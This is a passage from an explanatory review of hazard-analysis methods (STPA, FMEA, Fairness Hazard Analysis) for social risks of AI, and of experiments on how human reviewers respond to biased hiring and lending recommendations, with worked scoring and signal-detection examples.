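The most persuasive numbers, the 11 and 37 per cent, came from Kilby's models, not from STPA. STPA connected false positives to abandonment and untreated pain, which is useful for deciding what to measure. But without Kilby's work, the team could have listed "excessive false positives" as a hazard and not known whether the score produced any.

The study also did not compare STPA with any other method. The same seven people might have found the same hazards in an afternoon's discussion, or with FMEA and a checklist of social harms. Jatho and colleagues call the method repeatable, but no second team analysed either system independently. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the analysts' expertise, which makes an independent repeat more important.

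*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to visual artists' use of an image generator, which was a step towards comparing them. It only demonstrated the methods on one case and did not carry out a full analysis with either, so it cannot show which method finds more.

A fair test would use a system whose faults the organisers know but the analysts do not. Several teams would receive the same documents, and the organisers would assign each team at random to STPA, FMEA or ordinary discussion. They would count the real faults and false leads each team found and the hours it spent. The hospital cost score would have suited this test well before its fault became widely known in 2019. A company could use the design documents of an unreleased model if it later measured the model's errors and effects in each demographic group.

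A hazard analysis should also be judged by whether it changes anything. An earlier workshop version of the prescription study, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, aimed to identify risks and develop concrete design controls. The 2023 study stops at identifying hazards and unsafe actions, and neither the score's vendor nor a state took part. Someone with the authority to change the score's target, its display or the rules for refusing treatment would have to turn the findings into controls.

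## Hazard analysis as practitioners use it

The researchers who applied STPA to prescription scores and face recognition worked from documents, whereas people who assess social risks inside technology companies have products to launch and managers to persuade. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 such people at six companies between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Most worked for large multinationals and lived in North America. The sample therefore shows how committed specialists see the work, but includes few of the engineers who would have to change a product when specialists found a problem.

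### How companies looked for social risks

The interviewees had no common definition of a social risk. Many spoke of harm to users or society, some started from their company's published AI principles, and a smaller number thought in terms of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists looked for harms while engineers looked for failures. This difference in focus can determine which problems a team finds. For example, the hospital score that predicted spending harmed Black patients even though it had not failed in the engineers' sense.

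Staff usually began an assessment by listing possible harms, which they found through brainstorming and research on similar products. Engineers then tested the model's accuracy and sometimes compared error rates between groups or tried to provoke harmful outputs. They had to design new versions of these social tests for each project. After launch, the interviewees had no rigorous way to discover social harms and depended on users, journalists or outside auditors to report them.

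Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but a review achieves little if product teams can opt out. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for publications, and a thorough assessment could delay both. Responsibilities were also unclear, and one product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers had to check that a test dataset represented the product's users. Reviewers who found a problem often had no power to order a change (in STPA terms, they received feedback but had no control action), and some changes would take months or years.

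Other obstacles concerned data and knowledge. One manager had to produce test datasets within a month, which left little time to question the assumptions behind them. Many datasets lacked the information about people's identities needed to compare groups. An ethicist worried about judging products for the whole world from an American perspective. The people who could have corrected this were rarely on the project team, and bringing them in took time and money.

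### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

The interviewer then explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, and a discussion of about ten minutes followed. None of the interviewees was an expert in safety engineering.

The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. FMEA resembled exercises some of them already used, and they could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds badly to postcodes in poor areas. They found it harder to list a model's functions, because a large model has no separate part for each one. They also asked whether the severity score should reflect harm to the company, its users or society, and noted that nothing in FMEA prompts a team to study the setting in which people will use the model.

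STPA appealed to the practitioners because it begins with people and what they could lose. But it was less familiar, required more cooperation between teams and would need more training, so the practitioners wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it. One ethicist warned that a diagram of controls and feedback would reduce social relations to inadequate proxies. A product manager thought both methods were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

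The interviewees' enthusiasm is weak evidence for FMEA and STPA, since five minutes is too short to learn whether a method works. Their account of the obstacles deserves more weight because they had faced them at work.

Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can settle whether a technology is good for society. Their example is gender-classification software. Engineers might use FMEA or STPA to make it slightly safer, but this would not answer the objection that machines should not classify people's gender at all.

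For STPA, this limit depends partly on who lists the losses. A team could list "a machine assigns someone a gender without their consent" as a loss. If that is the product's purpose, no warning label or accuracy target will prevent the loss, and the analysis implies that the company should not build the product. But STPA cannot determine whether the loss outweighs the benefits, and a team with a launch date has little reason to list it. Welfare clients in Amsterdam, who were outside the development team, raised a similar objection to Smart Check.

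### Two methods on one image generator

Several of the same researchers tried both methods themselves in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated image generators. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages, and three colleagues commented. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72 hours.

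| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product for a client | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals do not mean that the methods are equally good, since neither set of lists was exhaustive and the items are of different kinds. Both methods revealed a problem the researchers had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove non-English text might also delete new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so an image generator trained on the remaining text could work poorly for artists from those groups.

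Only STPA revealed problems between teams. Ethics reviewers might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. The product team might also never see what the image filter was blocking, and so adjust the generator without knowing that it kept producing unsafe images. An analyst who examined only the filter would find neither problem.

In the third stage, STPA also covered a client who gives the film-maker late or overly restrictive instructions. FMEA missed this partly because the researchers had listed seven steps in the film-maker's work, from brainstorming to revising the storyboard, but analysed only the three between entering a prompt and selecting an image. Another weakness of the comparison is that the same person conducted both analyses from the same notes and could have carried ideas from one to the other.

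With FMEA, the analyst had to consider separately whether each filter might remove nothing, too little or too much. FMEA also produced scores, which STPA does not. A busy team will want to use scores to decide what to fix first, so it matters whether the scores are a sound basis for that decision.

### An FMEA row for a hiring model

Suppose that an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. One row of its FMEA might look like this (the scores are invented).

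| Part of the row | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Rank applicants by how well they would do the job | – |
| Failure mode | People with a career break rank below equally able people without one | – |
| Effect | Qualified parents and carers do not get an interview | Severity: 7 |
| Cause | The training data come from managers who avoided such applicants | Occurrence: 6 |
| Current control | Recruiters read the 50 highest-ranked applications | Detection: 9 |
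| Risk priority number | 7 × 6 × 9 | 378 |

The detection score is poor because the recruiters never see the good applicants whom the model ranks near the bottom. The bias counts as a failure only because of how the team worded the function. If they had written "predict whom our managers would hire", a model that copied the managers' prejudice would be working correctly, and the table would have no row for it.

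The team could ask recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications every month and compare applicants with and without career breaks. If this lowered the detection score to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 7 × 6 × 3 = 126. The team could instead retrain the model on a fairer measure of ability. If this lowered the occurrence score to 2, the number would also fall to 7 × 2 × 9 = 126.

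FMEA gives the two remedies the same number, but they affect applicants very differently. The monthly sample changes nobody's ranking until someone acts on the results. Retraining changes the rankings at once, but the employer would have no good way to check whether they had become fairer. With both remedies, the number would be 42 and the employer would know whether the retraining had worked.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

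A severe failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets the same risk priority number, 40, as a minor one with scores of 2, 4 and 5. The scores that FMEA multiplies are ranks, like finishing positions in a race. The runner in tenth place did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner in fifth, and a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. Multiplication makes sense for quantities such as probabilities and amounts of money. Suppose that the ranks in the two failures stand for these figures:

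| | Severe failure | Minor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | €1,000,000 | €100 |
| Probability of occurring | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of escaping detection | 10% | 50% |
| Expected loss | €10 | €0.05 |

The severe failure has 200 times the expected loss of the minor one, yet an FMEA team would give them equal priority.

The image generator study contains a milder example of the same problem. The researchers gave a severity of 10 to a failure to filter any sensitive personal data out of the training set. With an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 2, its risk priority number was 80. A filter that removed so much data that the training set became too small scored 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. A team working down the list would fix the small dataset before the missing privacy filter. A filter that removed only some of the sensitive data scored 315, so privacy still had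 a place above both on the list.

Slow and widespread harms are hard to score. A manufacturer can count broken valves, but nobody keeps a similar count of the words that disappear from training data or the carers who leave a profession because they cannot get interviews. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that a future social risk might be 10 or 90 per cent likely, with no way to know which. If the hiring team can agree only that severity lies between 5 and 8, occurrence between 3 and 8, and detection between 6 and 10, the risk priority number could be anywhere from 90 to 640. Recording that range would be more honest than choosing a number in the middle, and would show the team where it needs data.

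Harms can also accumulate across organisations. One rejection is a disappointment, and an employer might reasonably give it a severity of 4. But if 40 employers use the same model, all of them may reject the same person, who may then have to change profession. No single employer's FMEA would include that outcome. The company that sells the model can better assess this risk because it knows how many employers use the product.

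### Fairness Hazard Analysis

A newer method replaces the numbers with verbal ratings and covers people's decisions as well as software. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted it from preliminary hazard analysis, which engineers use before they have a detailed design. It has four steps:

1. Define the process, including its actors, activities, decisions and flows of information.
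2. Examine each step for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unfair treatment.
3. Assess each hazard's consequences, how it could affect later decisions, its impact and its likelihood.
4. Plan mitigations, which are changes to the process that would prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness.

Impact ranges from "none" to "critical". A "moderate" hazard may disadvantage some people and influence at least one decision. A "critical" hazard involves structural or systemic unfairness that may violate the law, ethical principles or the organisation's policies. Likelihood ranges from "rare", for hazards that occur only in exceptional circumstances, to "systemic", for hazards that the rules or structure of the process will keep producing. The table shows the level of risk for each combination of impact and likelihood, except that an impact of "none" always means no risk.

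| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

Verbal ratings avoid the false precision of the risk priority number, but a rare hazard with critical impact still gets the same "medium" as a systemic one with low impact. The impact and likelihood scales also overlap, because an unfair rule built into the process can raise both.

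Analysts give the rating "none" to intentional differences they consider justified, such as requiring a driving licence for a driving job. They record the difference but need not propose a mitigation. This is sensible, but it gives the analysts a lot of power. An organisation that considers its preference for graduates of famous universities justified could rate the impact "none" and propose no mitigation. Because the decision is recorded, others can at least challenge it.

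### Hazards in two recruitment processes

Broccia and colleagues tested the method on the recruitment processes of two organisations. Organisation A is an international manufacturer with about 2,000 employees, and Organisation B is a new school within a Swiss university, with about 150. The researchers interviewed a director at the manufacturer and two personnel specialists at the school, drew a diagram of each process and asked the participants to correct it. Two researchers then separately marked hazards on printed copies of the diagrams and compared their results.

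They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Only four of the 29 involved AI. For example, a language model might repeat stereotypes in job advertisements. A more unusual hazard was that, if the school used a language model to write interview questions, candidates who had practised with the same model might have an advantage. Most hazards came from people and procedures. Managers could tailor a job description to a favourite, reviewers could tire as they read applications, and senior members could dominate a selection committee.

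The hazards affected about 27 per cent of the elements in the manufacturer's process and 17 per cent in the school's, but this does not show that the school was fairer. The manufacturer's diagram had 45 activities and decision points and the school's had 70, so if these are the elements the researchers counted, the hazards affected about 12 in each. The percentage also depends on how finely the diagram divides the process, and it does not measure how many applicants are harmed.

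The separate searches show more clearly how much the results depend on the analyst. At the manufacturer, one researcher found 9 hazards and the other found 13, with 7 in common. At the school, they found 9 and 11, with 6 in common. A single analyst could therefore have missed more than a third of the hazards on the final list.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both researchers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here, the equivalent is to multiply the two researchers' counts and divide by the number of hazards they both found. This gives about 17 hazards at both the manufacturer (9 × 13 ÷ 7) and the school (9 × 11 ÷ 6), so the researchers together missed two or three in each process. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy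 to find and that the researchers do not share blind spots, though both already knew the method and one had led its development.

### Which mitigations the organisations accepted

The manufacturer's director considered most of the hazards realistic and thought none were missing. They generally accepted the mitigations of explicit selection criteria, advertising in more places, checks for conflicts of interest and independent reviews of job descriptions. But the feedback session lasted only 30 minutes, or two minutes for each hazard and its mitigation, which left little time for disagreement.

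The school's session lasted two hours and produced more corrections. The researchers had reported that nobody was responsible for checking that staff followed the recruitment procedure. One specialist replied that she supervised the whole process for professorships and that no appointment could go ahead without the required approvals. The participants were also concerned about informal personnel arrangements outside the official process, which the diagram had left out. The school already had many of the proposed mitigations in some form. One participant particularly liked the idea of collecting each committee member's assessment before the discussion, so that quieter members would have influence.

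The clearest resistance was to a standard application form, which the researchers proposed because they thought an attractive CV might impress reviewers regardless of the applicant's qualifications. The manufacturer's director called this hazard "super realistic" but rejected the form because it would burden applicants and spoil the company's personal approach. A structured scoring sheet for reviewers might reduce the same hazard without requiring anything from applicants. Broccia and colleagues conclude that analysts should separate the aim of a mitigation from the way it is carried out, and that people who run the process should help plan the mitigation.

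No job applicants took part, though they might have mentioned problems that a personnel department cannot easily see, such as interview times that exclude people with children. The ratings of impact and likelihood also went largely untested, because the researchers proposed a mitigation for every hazard. An organisation that could implement only three mitigations would have had to use the ratings to choose them.

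### Mapping a welfare tool with outsiders

Other researchers have tried to include people from outside the organisation. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that its developers wrote from the law, so unlike Amsterdam's Smart Check, it does not learn from past cases. The study is therefore more relevant to human oversight and the right to complain than to bias in training data.

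Six of the project's eight participants took part in the mapping. Two worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations. In three-hour workshops, they added notes and questions to a printed map of Avola and the bodies that govern it. The researchers had drawn the map mainly from the city's public register of algorithms. They later combined the six annotated maps and carried out the STPA themselves.

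The participants noticed different gaps. City staff added to the map the politicians who commission and approve such systems. Civil society staff added ways to complain and asked who had taken part in the official risk assessments. One pointed out that the register emphasised the caseworker's final say but could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decided, such as time pressure. The ombudsman's staff added least because they found the map too far removed from the people they help, and one remarked that the only human connection on it was the contact between citizen and caseworker.

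The analysis produced a plausible but hypothetical chain of events. Avola receives out-of-date information about a resident and recommends refusing the benefit. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because the program merely applies the law. The resident complains, but the city deals with each complaint separately and nobody notices that the same error is affecting others. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

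They attribute much of the analysis to the participants, and the register alone would have revealed little. But one of the most worrying discoveries came from an internal document the city had shared. When asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city had answered that they did occur but were too marginal to quantify. Without measuring them, the city could not know that they were marginal. Outsiders need access to such documents as well as a part in the analysis.

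The study also included no benefit claimants, the people with the most to lose. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because they understand both the system and the problems that residents bring to them. That is a reasonable way to examine complaint procedures, but claimants know other things. For example, the parents in the childcare benefits scandal could have explained from the start that the tax authority's letters did not tell them which document was missing.

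### Hazard lists drafted by language models

Practitioners at technology companies described lack of time as one of the obstacles, and a language model can draft a list of hazards in minutes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft such a list for an assistant that recommends hiking trails. Newer models have since far surpassed GPT-4o.

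The model first listed 20 groups of stakeholders, from hikers to local businesses. It then listed what each group valued and turned each value into a loss, for a total of 145. It generated 1,159 hazards for these losses and, under human supervision, merged them into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model also proposed 10 to 15 controls for each hazard.

A long list of losses and hazards is not necessarily a good one. The loss "lack of personalisation" only negates "personalisation", and the corresponding hazard, that the system does not support customisation, adds little more. Another hazard was the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring. By Leveson and Thomas's definition, this is a missing control rather than a hazard, because the absence of a dashboard does not itself endanger anyone.

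People still have to choose which hazards to work on. Judging 1,159 hazards at five minutes each would take about 97 hours, while the merged list of 50 would take about four. The researchers chose three of the 50 to design controls for: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring and users' inability to withdraw consent. They left out recommending trails during hazardous conditions, which could kill a hiker. This did no harm in a demonstration, but a company that made the same choice would have designed no control for the most serious hazard its exhaustive search had found.

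Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model or treat the analysis as paperwork. They want people to judge severity and decide where to focus. Better models will probably write more relevant lists, but a company under pressure to launch may still use them just to appear to have done an analysis.

Some tools start from harms that have already occurred. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, which finds incident reports related to the product a developer is building, and BLIP, which extracts undesirable effects of technology from online articles. Real incidents are useful for checking the harms a model suggests. But these sources mostly cover harms that someone noticed and reported, so slow and widespread ones are likely to be missing.

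Experiments with teams suggest that how much AI helps depends on the subject and the stage of the work. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 participants. AI help improved the quality of their assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference for software that allocates kidneys for transplant, where specialist knowledge matters more. Participants used the AI more to organise their ideas and plan responses than to come up with first ideas, and they preferred to decide when to ask it.

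*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) reports another experiment, in which teams that worked with a network of simulated stakeholders listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. The additional risks were indirect, later consequences, which people usually find harder to foresee. The higher count is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the risks were real or whether a developer would have acted on them.

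### Testing whether the controls prevent harm

These studies measured what practitioners thought of a method, how many hazards it identified or how well participants described the risks. None measured whether hazard analysis led to fewer people being harmed. Broccia and colleagues state that nobody implemented their mitigations to test the effect on recruitment.

Results from real recruitment would take time to collect. Suppose an employer shortlists 20 per cent of applicants with career breaks and hopes a structured scoring sheet will raise this to 30 per cent. The employer would need about 290 such applicants under each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. A school with 150 staff might wait years for that many. Comparing one year with the next could also mislead, because the jobs and applicants change. Assigning the new procedure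 to vacancies at random would give a fairer comparison.

The manufacturer could test some mitigations sooner with invented applications. It could show its reviewers the same qualifications in either a plain or an attractive layout, assigned at random. If the scores were almost equal, the director would have good reason to refuse the standard form. If the attractive version scored much higher, the company would know how much its personal approach disadvantaged applicants who are bad at designing a CV.

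## Experiments on people overseeing biased recommendations

Many organisations rely on a person as the last control against a biased model. A recruiter, caseworker or loan officer sees the recommendation and can reject it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this control on 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking. Their report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

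### Two advisers for 1,411 professionals

The researchers needed applicants whose later performance they knew, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, which stood for a job, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, which stood for a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. On average they solved 61 sums and returned 108 units.

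The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which made them fair only in a limited sense, since income can still carry information about gender. The researchers had first tried a toolkit for correcting bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once.

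In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no advice, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. Participants saw six characteristics of each applicant, and those with an adviser also saw its grades and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of adviser they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

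Even when the adviser rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair adviser no more often than the discriminatory one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair. How much they said they relied on the advice was unrelated to how often they followed it.

The bankers would have earned more by following the advice. Borrowers recommended by the generic adviser would have returned 120 units on average, but bankers with that adviser chose borrowers who returned 110. For the fair adviser, the figures were 115 and 107. Bankers without an adviser chose borrowers who returned 109. In hiring, the applicants recommended by the fair adviser solved an average of 61.2 sums, hardly more than applicants overall, so recruiters lost little by ignoring its advice.

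Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion." It is the opposite of automation bias, and one might expect it to protect applicants from a discriminatory model.

### What the advice did to gender and nationality bias

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination. Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians with otherwise similar profiles. The fair adviser removed the difference between men and women. The generic adviser shifted choices towards men, but the researchers' two accounts differ on how far. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the full report finds this reversal among male professionals, and that overall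 the generic adviser reduced discrimination against men.

The result for nationality is clearer. The generic adviser increased discrimination against Italians, most of all among Italian professionals, who had not discriminated against other Italians when they decided alone. The fair adviser did not eliminate the German professionals' bias against Italians. Its recommendations did not take nationality into account, but the screen still displayed it, so professionals could.

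Biased advice can do damage even if people follow it only 55 per cent of the time, because it always favours the same group. Suppose an adviser compares 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, each a man and a woman, and always recommends the man. If recruiters follow the advice 55 per cent of the time, they hire 550 men and 450 women. Men still have a clear advantage, even though 450 overrides look like vigorous oversight. Only overrides aimed at the bias would remove it, and the professionals made theirs partly to choose applicants who matched their own preferences.

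### Company interest and the decision to override

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why. They generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems.

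They were confident about other reasons for overriding the model. They thought they could judge a person's particular situation and "soft" qualities better than it could, and some doubted that it could account for how an applicant's characteristics affected one another. But they wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

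Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their answers point to a gap in many descriptions of human oversight, which give reviewers the power to override a recommendation without saying what that power is for. A loan officer who believes the job is to protect the bank will use an override to stop a bad loan, but may see no reason to override a refusal that treats the applicant unfairly at no cost to the bank.

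### Screening CVs with simulated advice

People agreed with biased advice much more often in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant screened applicants for up to four vacancies. The vacancies came from 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper or usher.

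For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. Other volunteers had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose that person. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

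The first vacancy came without advice, and the others came with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs, and also tested the same bias with the groups reversed. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

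The table compares the advice with the estimated probability that participants chose mostly white candidates, in per cent.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favours white candidates | High-status jobs: people do | Low-status jobs: advice favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
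| Moderate bias against them | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Severe bias against them | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

When the advice was moderately biased, people reproduced the bias almost exactly. They departed measurably from the advice only when the bias was severe, and even then about 90 per cent of choices for high-status jobs and about 85 per cent for low-status jobs followed the direction of the advice.

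A low opinion of the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called it poor still became about 45 points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against white candidates. Those who called it unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when equally severe bias contradicted them. They may have recognised only the more familiar kind of discrimination.

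The researchers also tested a possible remedy. Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs, and the other half afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case ones representing racial groups and social status, and some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first increased choices that ran against stereotypes by about 13 per cent.

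That result is only suggestive. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the specific comparisons behind the 13 per cent was significant on its own. The analysis also did not show that the test helped people resist biased advice specifically, rather than changing their choices in general. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their decisions, so any benefit probably came from the reminder about stereotypes.

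### Why agreement differed so much

The JRC's professionals followed strong advice 55 per cent of the time and the American participants about 90 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. In the Washington experiment, the four good candidates were equal by design, so participants had no strong reason to reject the recommended pair, and choosing that pair was enough to produce a majority from one group. The JRC's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals reasons to disagree with the advice. The professionals also had a financial interest in the result, no four-minute limit on reading CVs, and an explicit description of the adviser. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

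So neither percentage is a general estimate of how often reviewers accept advice. An employer would have to measure the rate for its own staff, screen and workload.

Both tasks also left out much of an overseer's job. Participants did not have to justify an override to a manager, deal with an angry applicant or screen hundreds of CVs a month. They worked with an adviser for a single session, too briefly to learn its tendencies or stop paying attention. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful about race and gender than they would be at work. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful still, or make them follow the recommendation because it is easier to defend. Simulated tasks can show that advice changes choices under controlled conditions, but not how many people lose a job or a loan because of it.

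### Recruiters and an algorithm at a Danish job portal

Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable to human involvement. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, an algorithm offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine the list and then search for more people, or skip it and use only their own searches. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

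Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be selected.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (top of its list) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
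| – contacts from the algorithm's list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted women at a more equal rate than the algorithm would have alone, and did slightly better than recruiters who skipped the list. Their choices from the list helped, but the most equal results came from the further searches they made after reading it. An overseer who can only approve or reject recommendations cannot add candidates the algorithm left out.

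The advantage of combining people and algorithm is less certain than the disadvantage of using the algorithm alone. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, based partly on the industry and the difficulty of the job. The algorithm's top recommendations were also slightly more equal for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies. Some of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore come from the choice of vacancies. Showing recruiters the list for a random half of the vacancies would settle this.

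The ratio also compares all the women and men in the database, whatever their qualifications. If the portal advertises many jobs for electricians, recruiters will contact more men even if they treat every woman fairly. The mix of jobs does not explain the whole gap, since Kaya and Bogers found that men had the higher contact rate within about 85 per cent of the 87 job categories. However, they did not check whether the women and men in each category were equally suited to each vacancy.

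### Oversight as signal detection

A reviewer can fail by accepting an unfair recommendation or by overturning a sound one, and the rate of agreement mixes the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell unfair or inaccurate outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which here means a general readiness to object or to accept, not bias against a group.

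Suppose that a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are unfair. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the unfair ones and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of the rest:

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound recommendations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops 30 unfair recommendations, lets 20 through and overturns 95 sound ones. Only 24 per cent of the overrides are correct, because sound recommendations are much more common than unfair ones. A manager who looked only at overrides might conclude that the reviewer was doing harm and should interfere less.

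A common measure of sensitivity, called *d′*, uses the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(share of unfair recommendations caught) − *z*(share of sound ones overturned)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For this reviewer, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. A reviewer who overrode at random would have a *d′* of zero, however many overrides they made.

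Telling the reviewer to be stricter or more lenient changes the response bias but not *d′*. The next table shows the results for the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | *d′* | Unfair ones stopped | Unfair ones let through | Sound ones overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.53 | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Stricter | 1.53 | 40 | 10 | 232 |
| More lenient | 1.53 | 15 | 35 | 19 |
| More sensitive | 2.49 | 40 | 10 | 48 |

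An instruction to "be more critical" would stop ten more unfair recommendations but also cause 137 more mistaken overrides. Better information or skill could stop the same ten while reducing mistaken overrides. A better model could have a similar effect. If the developers halved the number of unfair recommendations to 25, the original reviewer would let through only 10 and overturn about as many sound ones as before.

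In these terms, the JRC's professionals were ready to override but not sensitive to discrimination. They rejected the strongest advice about 45 per cent of the time whether the adviser was fair or not, even though the researchers had told them which adviser they had. This does not measure *d′* exactly, because not every recommendation from the generic adviser was unfair, but it does show that a high rate of overriding is poor evidence of effective oversight.

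Mistaken overrides can also introduce bias. Suppose that 65 of the 95 sound recommendations the reviewer overturned had favoured women and 30 had favoured men. Women would lose 35 more places than men through the reviewer's errors, which might outweigh the benefit of stopping the 30 unfair recommendations.

Unfair recommendations may also be so rare that the reviewer gets little practice at recognising them. The safety driver in Tempe had a similar problem because her automated car seldom needed help, but she could have seen the danger by looking at the road.

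### Bias that no single case reveals

Signal detection requires something to detect in the case under review, and with discrimination there is often nothing. In the Washington experiment, the four qualified candidates were about equally good, and participants had to shortlist either two white candidates and one Black candidate or the reverse. Either choice was equally defensible, so even the most expert reviewer would have had nothing to object to in a single list. Discrimination appeared only when the researchers counted which group had the majority across many shortlists.

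Totals from a small number of decisions are also weak evidence of bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which a model selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the model gave every applicant the same 35 per cent chance, it would still select more men than women about four times in ten.

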